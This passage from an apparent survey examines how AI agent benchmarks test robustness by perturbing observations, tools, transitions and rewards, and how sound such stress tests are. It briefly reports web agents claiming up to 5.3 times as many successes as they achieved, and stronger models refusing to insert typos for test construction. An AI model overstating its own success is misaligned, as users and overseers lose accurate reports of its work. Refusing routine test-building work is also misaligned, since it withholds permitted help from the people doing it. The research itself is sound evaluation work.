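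The largest change is a new domain. Sierra released the current version of *τ-bench*, called τ³-bench, in March 2026. It adds a bank to the existing shop, airline and telephone company. Harbor's *tau3-bench*, a packaged copy of the benchmark, has 375 tasks across the four domains. The bank's agent has to search 698 documents for the rules that apply, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench reports that it solved only 40% when given exactly the right documents. Since the tasks are the same, comparing these two results isolates the effect of having to search. A difference between bank and shop scores has no single identifiable cause, because the rules, tools, information and difficulty all change together. The release also corrected faulty tasks in the older domains, so scores from 2024 and 2026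 may be based on different answer keys.

### Simulated users who vary

Yao and colleagues treat pass^k as partly a measure of how well an agent copes with changes in the simulated customer's wording. In the Princeton study's terms, pass^k therefore mixes consistency with a little robustness. If an agent fails in some runs, we can't tell from the score whether the customer's wording or the agent's own randomness was responsible.

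The simulated user can also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found such mistakes in 40% of the retail conversations they checked in *τ-bench*, and serious ones in 12%. In their telephone tasks, the figures were 16% and 6%. They attribute the improvement to the simulated phone, because a tool reports what the screen shows and the user no longer has to invent it. They also described some users as at ease with technology and others as struggling with it. They assigned these descriptions to tasks at random and did not run each task with both, so comparing the two groups of users also means comparing different tasks.

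The choice of model for the simulated user matters too. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks on a desktop computer, has a simulated user who answers questions and gives permission in some tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used one model, qwen3.7-plus, as both the agent and the user, and for part of the marking. A team that did the same with another model would change all three at once, and could not attribute the difference between the two scores to the agent alone.

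*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter design, which has customers speak aloud in 278 of the *τ²-Bench* tasks. In the clean condition, a customer with an American accent speaks on a quiet telephone line and never interrupts. The realistic condition adds other accents, street noise, coughs, dropped audio and interruptions. Further conditions add only the noise, only the accents, or only the interruptions and similar conversational habits. The tools, the database and the required result stay the same, and a fixed random seed gives every agent the same noise. Three commercial voice systems solved between 31% and 51% of the tasks in the clean condition and between 26% and 38% in the realistic one. Because the tasks match, each system's drop from the clean to the realistic condition is a robustness gap for the observation channel, and the single-factor conditions help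 explain it. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) extends this family of benchmarks to customers who express emotions, in ten domains.

### Events and faults inside the environment

In *τ-bench* and ThinkingBox-Bench, nothing happens until the agent acts, whereas callers in *τ-Voice* may interrupt the agent. Some simulations include events that the agent did not cause, but when those events occur still depends on its actions. One example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a small business. According to *ARE* (2025), time in Vending-Bench advances only when the agent acts, and the day's news arrives in a batch every simulated morning. *ARE* describes a platform for building environments in which time passes whether or not the agent acts.

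*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the main benchmark on that platform, simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools and has 800 human-written scenarios. Each scenario contains the user's request and a graph of events. An event can happen at a set time or after another event, such as a friend's reply one minute after the agent writes to her. With the same starting state and random seed, the environment behaves the same way each time.

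In the adaptability scenarios, the agent first carries out a request, such as arranging to view a flat with a friend. The friend then proposes another time, and the agent has to move the appointment. Froger and colleagues check the original arrangement before they trigger the friend's reply, so an agent that gets the arrangement wrong never faces the change. This saves computing time, but a failure may have nothing to do with adapting. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 57.9% on scenarios that need only a sequence of actions and 38.1% on the adaptability scenarios. The two sets contain different scenarios, so the difference of about 20 points is not a robustness gap.

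Scores on timed tasks also depend on the speed of the model and the servers that run it. Simulated time passes while a model generates text, so a slow model reaches an event later than a fast one does. In one task, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a taxi, and order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting solved none of the timed tasks. When Froger and colleagues let the model answer in zero simulated time, it solved 34.4%.

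Gaia2 also compares clean and perturbed runs of the same scenarios. Froger and colleagues added noise to a subset of 160 scenarios: random tool failures, changes to the names or arguments a tool expects, and irrelevant events such as spam. They could keep the same answer key because their checker evaluates only actions that change something, not how the agent looks up information. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 31.2% without noise to 23.8% at the default noise level. But it was 35.0% at the low level, higher than without noise, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. Because all three types of noise were added together, the results also don't show which type caused any drop in accuracy.

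### Live services and sandboxes

Every environment described so far is a sandbox, a closed copy of some part of the world that the tester controls. Other benchmarks send the agent to the live web. GAIA, the older benchmark of questions for a general assistant, keeps its questions and answers fixed while agents search the open web. BFCL moved partly in this direction with version 4 in July 2025. Its maintainer, the Gorilla project, announced tasks in which the agent searches the web and recovers from errors, along with tests of memory and sensitivity to format. The search tasks belong to a group that counts for 40% of the overall score, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks.

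In a live environment, agents face real changes as often as they really occur, and no designer has to imagine them. Pages move, search results change order and sites go down. But the tester cannot repeat the conditions and often does not know what they were. If an agent answers 60% of the questions in March and 52% in September, the company that supplies the model may have altered it, a few useful sites may have closed, or the search service may have been slow that day. Rerunning an older agent on the same day as the new one would show how much the web had changed, but not which part.

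Some changes affect scores for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. According to EvalScope, BFCL's search results may all be zero if the tester's account with the search company runs out of credit. Changes can also raise scores. The Princeton group found agents going straight to websites that had published GAIA's answers. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested its models only on the parts of BFCL that run offline.

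In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) describe this choice as a fundamental trade-off and say the advantage of a sandbox is control over variation in the software. The disadvantage is that a sandbox contains only the changes its designers thought of, at frequencies they chose. In the realistic condition of Ray and colleagues' *τ-Voice*, about 2% of audio frames go missing and a sudden noise occurs about once a minute. A call centre with bad mobile connections might lose far more audio, and the *τ-Voice* scores would then be too optimistic for it, even if another laboratory could reproduce them exactly.

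Several benchmarks try to keep tasks realistic while controlling part of the environment. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) introduced Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks in 32 real applications. It sets up the data in each application before the agent starts and runs every task in its own container, a sealed-off part of the computer, so that tasks cannot interfere with one another. Its requests are deliberately vague, as users' requests often are. The applications may still change when their makers update them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses 31 websites that the tester hosts. Its tasks take agents more than 250 steps on average, against fewer than 30 in the first version, and over that many steps an outage on a real site would be more likely to disrupt a run. The benchmark comes as a dated release with its own copies of the desktop and the websites, so later testers can use the same ones.

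Researchers can also check one part of a sandbox against reality. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced *τ-bench*'s simulated customers with people and kept the 165 tasks, the agent and the grading the same, so any systematic difference in the agent's score comes from the customers. The same approach would work for a simulated payment service if a company let test agents use the real one.

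### How reinforcement learning built shift into its tests

A reinforcement learning agent that plays the same few video game levels millions of times can memorise them. To address this, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates a practically endless supply of levels. The levels differ in layout, artwork, and where and when objects appear. Each game's rules stay the same, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

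*Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual test. The agent trains on the first 200 levels of a game, then plays levels from the whole range. The difference between its scores on the 200 levels and on the full range shows how much of its skill depends on having seen a level before. This is the strategy of new tasks in the same environment, but it has an advantage that agent benchmarks lack, because the tester decides what the agent trains on. Someone testing a commercial language model usually cannot tell which of the tasks, or similar ones, were in its training data.

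Procgen doesn't alter the transitions, but other tests do. The same paper uses 26 Atari games with "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's last move instead of making the new one. An agent that has memorised a perfect sequence of moves can then no longer rely on it and has to react to what is on the screen.

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) disturbs all four channels separately. In one task, Hopper, the agent controls a simulated one-legged robot. The robot's state consists of 11 numbers, such as joint angles, and its action consists of three numbers that control its motors. The tester can add random errors to the observed state, the action or the reward, or can alter the simulation's physics. A harsher mode selects disturbances to observations or actions to do as much harm as possible, which is closer to an attack than to ordinary wear.

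A tester can double the error on a robot's joint angle and plot how performance falls, because everything that passes between the robot and its environment is a number. Changes to a tool description have no such scale, so nobody can say that a renamed parameter is twice as large a change as a misspelt product. Designers of agent benchmarks therefore have to build and justify each perturbation individually.

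For each channel, the table sorts the benchmarks by what differs between runs or test conditions. "Fixed" means the benchmark's basic design includes no deliberate change to that channel. Among the benchmarks for language-model agents, only Gaia2 deliberately varies the observations, the tools and the transitions. None varies the reward, although changed reward information caused the largest losses in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

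| Benchmark | Observation | Action | Transition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench and ThinkingBox-Bench | User's wording, by chance | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| τ-Voice | Accents, noise and interruptions, set by the tester | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| BFCL, version 4 | Missing parameters, long context, format; live search results | Missing functions | Live search service, uncontrolled | Fixed |
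| GAIA | Live web pages, uncontrolled | Fixed | Live websites, uncontrolled | Fixed |
| Gaia2 | Irrelevant events | Changed tool names or arguments | Tool failures, scheduled events, a running clock | Fixed |
| Procgen | New layouts and artwork | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Robust Gymnasium | Errors in the observed state | Errors in the action | Altered physics | Errors in the observed reward |

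## What makes a changed task a fair test

Researchers usually build a stress test by perturbing the tasks of an existing benchmark, called the base benchmark. They want the robustness gap to equal the effect of the perturbation. This requires eight conditions, and a test that violates any of them can lead to a wrong conclusion about the agent.

### The eight conditions

A changed task must keep the original goal. Suppose a designer rewords a customer's request to refund a water bottle and, in the process, changes "to my credit card" to "to my gift card", but keeps the old answer key. An agent that does what the customer now asks will fail, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the rewording confused it.

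The changed task must still be solvable, meaning that at least one path leads to a correct result. That path may require extra steps, such as retrying a call after a timeout or asking the customer a question. If the return tool fails on every call and agents have no other way to issue a refund, they all score zero, and the tester wrongly blames them for the outage.

Only one thing should change at a time. If the designer misspells the request and renames the return tool in the same run, a developer who sees the lower score may fix the wrong problem. Combinations are worth testing, but each change also needs its own runs. For example, an agent might score 82% on clean tasks, 78% with the misspelling, 74% with the renamed tool and 62% with both. The changes lower the score by 4 and 8 points separately but by 20 together, so 8 points come from the combination.

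Clean and perturbed runs must be paired, with the same tasks, model, scaffold and limits. Pairing reduces the influence of chance and prevents bias from comparing different sets of tasks. Suppose the tasks that use a return tool are harder than the rest. If a tester renames the tool and compares accuracy on those tasks with clean accuracy on all tasks, accuracy will appear to fall even if the new name does no harm.

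The scorer has to fit the changed task. If it allows only one call to the return tool, an agent that repeats the call after a timeout is marked as failing even though the customer gets the right refund. The tester then wrongly concludes that the agent can't recover from timeouts.

The strength of the change should be adjustable. Every agent looks robust when the change is very mild, as in Princeton's fault tests, where automatic retries hid most faults from the agents. If the change is very strong, all agents look equally fragile, and adding a second change seems to have no effect. For example, Zhou and colleagues combined a misspelling with misleading information about a tool, and a small model scored 6.9% both with the misleading information alone and with the two combined. The model's accuracy was already so low that this result doesn't show that misspellings are harmless.

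Testers also need to fix random seeds and software versions. A seed may determine which calls fail. If it varies, one agent may lose the payment service when it needs it while another loses a search it did not need, and the tester could mistake luck for robustness. Grading can vary too. *Veritas* (2026), a study of the programs that check agents' work, excluded two software-repair tasks because the verdicts on them changed between repeats.

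Lastly, the change should be one that happens in real use. An agent may fail when every tool has a random string for a name, but a developer who spends a month fixing this won't have helped any customer. A bug report is enough to show that a fault can occur, but measuring how often it does requires records of real use.

Some of these conditions conflict. Customers often leave out something the agent needs, so deleting information from a request is realistic, but it can make the task unsolvable. Much of the design of *AgentPerturb* is meant to handle this conflict.

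### How AgentPerturb edits a task

*AgentPerturb* modifies tasks from Toolathlon and from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each edit removes information, adds redundant information or introduces incorrect information in one of four things the agent reads: the user's request, the procedures it should follow, context carried over from earlier work, or the tool contract, which describes the tools and their arguments. Combining the three types of edit with the four targets gives 12 families of perturbation, which the paper illustrates with a coding task.

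| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | No value for a cache setting | An earlier, unrelated deployment request | The branch "release" instead of "main" |
| Procedures | No approval condition | An obsolete review process beside the current one | "Merge before test" instead of "test before merge" |
| Carried-over context | No error trace from the earlier session | Discussion of another project | A setting credited to the wrong module |
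| Tool contract | No mention of a required argument | Several names for the same operation | "search-code" in the description, "search_code" on the server |

Of the four channels, these edits change observations and the set of available tools. They do not make a working tool fail during a run or alter the reward.

The construction has four steps. In the first, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the clean task and picks a target and type of change that suit it. For example, a task governed by written policies allows a change to procedures. This choice had little influence on the published results, because each of the 25 tasks from each benchmark ended up with a version from all 12 families.

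Next, a language model rewrites the chosen component, guided by examples for that target and type. Its instructions require it to preserve the meaning of numbers, dates, names and the expected answer. To make a request redundant, it adds at least 300 words of plausible backstory, repeats the main requirement, or digresses. To make a tool list redundant, it adds three to six fake or near-duplicate tools. The instructions forbid words such as "fake" and "benchmark", which might reveal the test to the agent, and phrases such as "double-check", which might make the agent more careful than usual. The software puts the rewritten text into a copy of the task and leaves the grading files unchanged.

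The third step is to adapt the scoring where necessary. For most edits, the designers keep the base benchmark's scorer, which checks the final answer or the state of the environment, so the agent can get there by any route. If missing information prevents the agent from finishing straight away, the designers attach a note requiring the agent to ask for it, and a simulated user then supplies it.

Finally, a language model that took no part in the editing compares the clean and changed versions. It checks that only the declared target changed, that the goal is the same, that a path to the expected result remains, and that the task still runs. If the base benchmark has its own validation programs, they check the format and run the tests. A version that fails any check is regenerated.

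One finance task shows how the adapted scoring is meant to work. The agent has to calculate how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer. The stock market values the buyer at X times its annual earnings, the buyer pays Y times earnings for the target company, and the target earns Z. The added value is

(X − Y) × Z = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

in millions of dollars. The perturbation deletes the 17.1 from a plan that the agent has inherited from an earlier conversation. The correct answer is unchanged, but the agent now needs to ask for the missing multiple. In the published run it did not ask. It calculated 4.5 × 466 = 2,097, which is the price of the company, and reported that as the value added.

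However, the 17.1 still appears twice in a slide deck that the agent can open, so a careful agent could find the figure and reach 5,871.6 without asking. If the scorer requires a question, this agent fails for finding the figure itself. If the scorer accepts either route, the task is fair, but it measures whether the agent looks for missing information, not specifically whether it asks. The method description requires the agent to ask, but the discussion of the failed run treats rereading the deck as another way to recover.

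The branch example in the table has a more basic problem. If the user's request names "release" and nothing else the agent can read mentions "main", an agent that works on "release" is following the request. Under the verifier's rule, an edit that makes a different answer correct should fail the goal check. The examples are only schematic, so this doesn't show that the test contains such an edit, but it does show how easily an "incorrect" request can become a different request.

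Some versions may also change more than one thing. APEX-Agents tasks have no earlier conversation, so to test changes to context, the language model invents a conversation that fits the request and then perturbs it. If the clean run has no conversation, the two runs differ in both the added conversation and the error inside it. Long additions can distract an agent even when they are harmless. A control run with the invented conversation but without the error would separate the two effects.

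The choice of tasks may also skew the results. The 25 Toolathlon tasks are the ones, out of 79, whose clean run and 12 perturbed runs all finished within the computing budget. This rule probably favours tasks that are shorter and need less computing, so the measured losses may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

### How AgentRobustBench works

AgentRobustBench, by Zhou and colleagues, uses short tasks instead of long ones to allow tighter control, and it covers all four channels. Its 199 tasks come from five existing benchmarks: 74 from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from BFCL, and 21 each from RoTBench and ToolAlpaca. Each task is a single turn with one accepted answer. For example, an agent might be asked "What is the capital of Brazil?" and given three tools, which look up capitals, largest cities and populations. It passes if it calls the capital tool with "Brazil" as the argument.

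The 22 perturbation types fall into four groups:

- Observation (4 types): typos in the request, or a paraphrase of the request, the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions.
- Action (6 types): in five, a second tool has the same name as the correct one but lacks a description or parameters, or has wrong ones. In the other, the list gains tools that look similar but do different jobs.
- Reward-related metadata (6 types): the tool list gains a competitor to the correct tool, along with information about cost or response time and names that may point the wrong way.
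- Transition (6 types): the tool returns a timeout, a rate limit, an authentication error, a server error, a malformed response or a message that its format has changed.

In the transition group, a fixed error message replaces the result of the agent's first call. The agent then gets one more turn, and the score depends only on that turn. It gets full credit for making the correct call again and none for giving up or making a wrong call. All scoring follows fixed rules. Not every type of perturbation suits every task, so the 199 tasks produce 3,522 perturbed cases.

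For each channel, the table lists the average, smallest and largest loss in accuracy across the 21 models. Zhou and colleagues trained two of those models themselves.

| Channel | Average loss | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 3 points | 1 to 5 |
| Action | 15 points | −1 to 20 |
| Reward-related metadata | 41 points | 32 to 51 |
| Transition | 29 points | 17 to 58 |

Most models lost 10 to 20 points in the action channel. Larger models generally had higher clean accuracy, but they did not reliably lose fewer points. LoopTool, a family of models trained to call tools, lost 30 points to transition faults at 8 billion parameters and 40 at 32 billion.

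### How far the four losses can be trusted

The benchmark meets several of the conditions well. All models receive the same error messages, nearly all ran without random sampling, and the observation and transition tests use the same 199 tasks as the clean test. The losses in the other two channels are harder to interpret.

Two of the six reward-related types, those with abbreviated tool names, change the correct answer. In Zhou and colleagues' published version of the Brazil question, the tool list gains an entry called "cou_info.cap", which becomes the only accepted answer. An agent that still calls the original capital tool fails, although the question has not changed and expresses no preference about cost or speed. On average, models lost about 55 points on these two types and about 31 on the other four. Without the two, the loss from reward-related metadata would be about the same as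 the loss from transition faults, so the ranking of the two largest losses depends on a doubtful answer key.

The reward-related tests also aren't fully paired. They contain 696 cases, an average of 116 tasks per type, but Zhou and colleagues subtract accuracy on these cases from clean accuracy on all 199 tasks. The reported loss is therefore too large if the included tasks are harder than the rest, and too small if they are easier. Most of the duplicate-tool tests leave out tasks too. MUA-RL-32B scored up to 6 points higher with duplicates. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra tools helped it choose, but it may have been better at the tasks that remained.

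The scorer in the transition tests can penalize a reasonable response to an error. Repeating a call makes sense after a timeout, but it usually achieves nothing after a message that the credentials are invalid or expired. A good agent might instead tell the user that somebody has to renew them, and the scorer would give it zero. The bug report behind this perturbation type describes a missing authorization header, which repeating the call would not supply. A rate limit calls for a pause, which the test cannot represent. The models lost an average of 49 points on authentication errors and 43 on rate limits, compared with 15 on timeouts and 14 on malformed responses. The average loss of 29 points therefore includes some reasonable decisions not to try again as well as failures to recover.

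Single-turn tests can fail an agent that would have completed the task in a longer conversation. In one published example, a small model received a timeout when it looked up a customer's bank balance, and it asked the customer for the access token again. The question was unnecessary, and the model scored zero, but in a longer conversation the customer could have answered and the model could have finished the task. Single-turn tasks also hide some kinds of damage. A fault on the first call occurs before the agent has changed anything. If a payment service fails on the tenth call, after the agent has cancelled an order but before it has refunded the money, the agent has to work out what it has already done.

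The fault always occurs at the first call, which makes models comparable but tests only one level of severity. Zhou and colleagues tested one 3-billion-parameter model on a harsher version in which the timeout could recur up to three times. Its accuracy fell from 47.7% with a single timeout to 14.6%. The second figure would be more useful to a shop whose payment service goes down for ten minutes at a time.

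The choice of models also limits the results. Twenty of the 21 are open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the other is o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Zhou and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Their finding that size does not remove the losses covers only the range from 8 to 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about today's strongest models. *AgentPerturb* tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, but it used other perturbations and tasks, so its results don't show how those models would do on Zhou and colleagues' tests.

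The evidence that the changes happen in real use is better than in most benchmarks, though uneven. Zhou and colleagues reread every bug report they cited and replaced two that did not describe the relevant fault. They found a direct match for 18 of the 22 types. For the other four, including both types with abbreviated names, they rely on related reports and on published measurements of how descriptions affect tool choice. Some of the direct matches concern a different failure from the one tested. In the report about duplicate tool names, OpenAI's software kit froze before the model could choose between the tools. The report shows that duplicate names occur in real systems, but not that they lead models to pick the wrong tool.

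The four losses still give a reasonable first estimate for small models on short tasks: losses from observations are small, and losses from the other channels are larger. The exact sizes, and which of the two largest ranks first, are much less certain.

### Language models as editors and checkers

Writing thousands of perturbations by hand is slow, so designers use language models for much of the work. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models tended to correct typos silently or refuse to add them, so they used the older GPT-4o-mini to add typos. They told it not to alter names, but one of its edits changed a patient's name to "Jonh" and a doctor's to "Dr. Smmith". An agent that copies such a name exactly as the user wrote it may be acting correctly but still fail, because the answer key has the original spelling.

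To check the edits, Zhou and colleagues had another language model rate how closely the meanings matched in 196 pairs of original and changed text, on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample covered typos and the three kinds of paraphrase. Each of the four averaged above 4.7, and no pair scored 2 or lower. This is good evidence that most edits are sound, but the samples are small. If a sample of 50 contains no bad edits, the true share of bad edits could still be as high as about 6% (the value of q at which (1 − q)⁵⁰ is 0.05). The average loss from changed observations is only 3 points, so a few percent of broken tasks could account for much of it. One paraphrase changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent that took the new description literally would enter the wrong number. The rating model gave this pair a 3, which counted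 as acceptable.

The rating did not cover the similar-looking tools that a language model had also written. If one of them can do the task, an agent that correctly chooses it still fails the test.

Human review can find problems that automatic checks miss. *τ-Emotion-Bench* generated tasks with reference solutions, replayed the solutions to make sure they worked, and used a language model to settle unclear cases. A manual review of all 580 tasks then found 101 (17%) that needed correction. A person was also given some of the tasks that every model had failed, and completed them using the same kind of tool calls. This proves that those tasks are solvable, whereas a verifier that only reads a task, as in *AgentPerturb*, can only judge whether it seems solvable. If the person had failed, the tasks might still have been solvable but hard.

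A model that selects the perturbations may have an advantage if it is also tested on them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selected the perturbations in *AgentPerturb* and was one of the ten models tested. It had the second-smallest relative loss on APEX-Agents but the fifth-smallest on Toolathlon, so any advantage is probably modest. Using a model from outside the comparison to select the perturbations would avoid this problem.

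### Errors already in the base tasks

If the original task is faulty, the changed version will be faulty too, even if the edit is perfect. The Princeton group dropped 24 faulty tasks from the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*. One of the bug reports that Zhou and colleagues cite is about the same benchmark, where a tool that searches for one-stop flights was described as searching for direct flights.

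Other benchmarks have similar problems. *SALUS* (2026) checked a random sample of 200 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. BIRD's maintainers later changed 21 of the 68 and left the rest as they were. *Memento No More* (2025) reviewed the 300 tasks of OfficeBench, which tests agents on office software, and found wrong source files, unclear instructions and checks that did not match the task. After repairs, 286 tasks were usable. One of the problems was a tool that sometimes misread text in images, so agents had to deal with an unreliable tool even in the condition that was meant to be clean.

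Different kinds of error distort the robustness gap in different ways. Suppose an agent solves 80% of sound tasks in clean runs and 60% in perturbed runs, a gap of 20 points and a relative loss of 25%. If 24 of 50 tasks have answer keys that no agent can satisfy, the scores fall to 0.52 × 80 = 41.6% and 0.52 × 60 = 31.2%. The gap shrinks to 10.4 points, which makes the agent look almost twice as robust, but the relative loss is still 25%.

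If the agent instead passes the 24 tasks whatever it does, both scores rise by 48 points, to 89.6% and 79.2%. The gap is still 10.4 points, but the relative loss falls to about 12%. Dividing by clean accuracy therefore corrects for impossible tasks but not for tasks that are too easy.

A perturbation can make a sound task too easy. According to *Veritas*, the reference solutions to 24 of the airline tasks in *τ²-Bench* make no call that changes the database. (This count is separate from the 24 faulty tasks in the older benchmark.) The customer may, for example, want something that the airline's policy forbids. If a tester adds a timeout to such a task, an agent that gives up immediately leaves the database as the answer key requires, so a check of the database alone would count giving up as recovering from the fault.

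Running the reference solution before the test catches some of these problems. When *Veritas* did this on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the reference solution failed the benchmark's own tests on 22 of 66 tasks, another 10 gave no verdict, and one environment could not be built. *Veritas* attributes these failures to its own setup of the environments, not to faulty tasks. The failed tasks would still have been useless in a stress test, because every agent would have failed them with or without a perturbation. A perturbed task also needs a second reference solution that includes the recovery, such as repeating a call or asking the user a question.

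Keeping only the tasks that an agent solved in its clean run ensures that they are possible, but using the same run as the baseline creates a false gap between clean and perturbed accuracy. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on every task and the perturbation has no effect. On the selected tasks, clean accuracy is 100% by construction, while perturbed accuracy is about 70%, so the tester reports a loss of 30 points. Testers can avoid this error by selecting the tasks with separate runs, then repeating the clean condition for the comparison.

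## Changed observations

An observation shift changes what an agent reads or sees, but not the task or the correct action. In the decision process, only the observation probabilities, O, change. Liu and colleagues' rule for testers is to add noise to the text an agent receives without changing the correct action.

"The same action" has to mean an action with the same effect. If a web page moves its "Submit" button, an agent that clicks at screen coordinates has to click somewhere else to submit the same form.

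A tester can change the user's words, the appearance of a screen or the output of a tool. The effect on accuracy depends mostly on which of these the tester changes, and ranges from almost nothing to a loss of more than half.

### The user's wording and language

Typos and paraphrases reduced most models' performance only slightly in the tests by Zhou and colleagues and in the Princeton study's airline tasks. Changing the language reduces performance much more, even when the model understands the request.

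*Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam et al., 2026) measured this with single-turn tasks from BFCL, in which a model picks one of several functions and fills in its arguments. GPT-5 translated the requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language that is rare in training data, and speakers of each language checked the translations. The function names, descriptions and accepted answers stayed in English. If a user asks in Chinese for a week's weather in New York, the accepted call still has "New York" as its location. Models often chose the right function but copied the city's Chinese name into the call. The paper calls this error "parameter value language mismatch".

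They tested 13 models. Liu and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the study, list the error rates for five of them.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

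GPT-5's error rate increases the least in Chinese, but it still doubles. All five models make fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they are less proficient in Igbo. They rarely copy Igbo words into the arguments, so misunderstandings make up a larger share of their errors in that language.

To separate the two causes, Luo and colleagues also translated everything except the words that belong in the arguments, so a Chinese sentence might contain "New York" in English. Several models, including GPT-5, made fewer errors on these mixed requests than on full translations, and some did at least as well as in English. This is good evidence that the models understood the Chinese, but it may overstate how well, because the few English words also show the model which words to copy.

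The strict scoring inflates some of the losses. An argument must match the answer key exactly, so a synonym counts as an error. When Luo and colleagues paraphrased the English requests, errors rose substantially for this reason. Translation can cause the same problem. The checkers allowed "queen-size bed" to be translated as "a large bed" in languages with no exact equivalent, and a model that then asked for a large bed was marked wrong. Luo and colleagues defend exact matching because it shows whether a call would run without further help. That is reasonable for a tool that accepts only fixed codes, but a hotel's search tool might accept both phrases.

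Luo and colleagues tried three simple repairs: telling the model to write arguments in English, translating the request before the call, and translating the arguments after it. Each reduced the number of foreign-language arguments in Chinese and Hindi, but none brought accuracy back to the English level, partly because translation replaced some expected words with synonyms. For Igbo, the repairs helped little and sometimes made results worse. Training may work better. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), which extends BFCL to several languages, found that fine-tuning on correct examples alone removed a large share of these errors.

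### The look of a screen or page

A computer-use agent works from screenshots and acts by clicking and typing. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents cope with cosmetic changes irrelevant to the task. They ran each task in the first version of OSWorld three times without changes. They compared these runs with a second set of three, which consisted of the first unchanged run and two runs in cosmetically altered environments.

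| Model | pass^1, unchanged | pass^1, altered | pass^3, unchanged | pass^3, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

To see which differences could be chance, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two tests that compare the same tasks in both conditions. McNemar's test looks at whether the agent solved a task in all three runs. It ignores tasks whose status stayed the same and calculates

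χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost)

where "gained" is the number of tasks that became consistently solved and "lost" the number that stopped being so. A value above about 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Claude had a net loss of 20 tasks, which was significant. GPT-5 had a net loss of 10, which was not. For a net loss of 10 to stay below 3.84, at least 28 tasks must have changed status, nine or more of them for the better. With that much movement in both directions, randomness alone could explain the difference.

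The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes per task, from zero to three, so it also detects a fall from two successes to one. It ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of gains and losses. Claude averaged 0.08 fewer successes per task, which was also significant. Only two of the three runs used altered environments, so Claude's success rate in those runs was about 4 percentage points lower, a larger drop than the one in the pass^1 column.

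Kimi's performance hardly changed, which may mean that it is less sensitive to appearance. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest instead that it was already too unreliable for the alterations to matter, but it consistently solved over a third of the tasks in the unchanged environment, so its performance had room to fall.

Clearer instructions had a larger effect than a changed appearance. When the group rewrote the tasks to state what the evaluation program checks, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. This rewriting adds information, so it isn't a pure observation shift, but it shows that some of the agents' inconsistency came from vague tasks.

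Agents also do worse when web pages change. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten websites built for the benchmark. The models received both screenshots and the page's code. One condition changed text sizes, rotated parts of the page and moved them around. Another cluttered the code with fragmented text, hidden elements and decoys. On average, agents passed about 54% of checkpoints on the original pages, 46% with the visual changes and 50% with the cluttered code. All eight models did worse in both conditions, so the effect is probably real despite its modest size. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 13 percentage points with the visual changes but by less than 4 with the cluttered code, which suggests that it relied heavily on the screenshots. Graduate students passed every checkpoint in every condition, so the changes did not make the tasks impossible.

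Bai and colleagues also kept the pages' appearance the same but changed how they responded to the agent's actions. When 35% of actions failed at random, the average fell to 46%, and pop-up windows lowered it to 43%. It fell furthest when some buttons needed a double click instead of a single one, to 31% if the page explained the new rule and 26% if it did not. Under the double-click rules, agents also claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. Agents therefore coped better with changes to a page's appearance than with changes to how it worked.

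### The output of tools

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, changed each stage of a single tool call. They wrote 40 simulated tools that always return the same output for the same arguments, and used 16 of them in the main experiment. For each of seven models, the experiment has 48 original tasks, 14 types of perturbation and three levels of severity. With four sets of clean runs, that makes

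7 × (4 × 48 + 14 × 3 × 48) = 15,456

runs. The large total still rests on 48 tasks. The table shows average success for each family of perturbations.

| What changes | Examples | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Clean run | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | Internal-looking names, vaguer descriptions | 91.8% |
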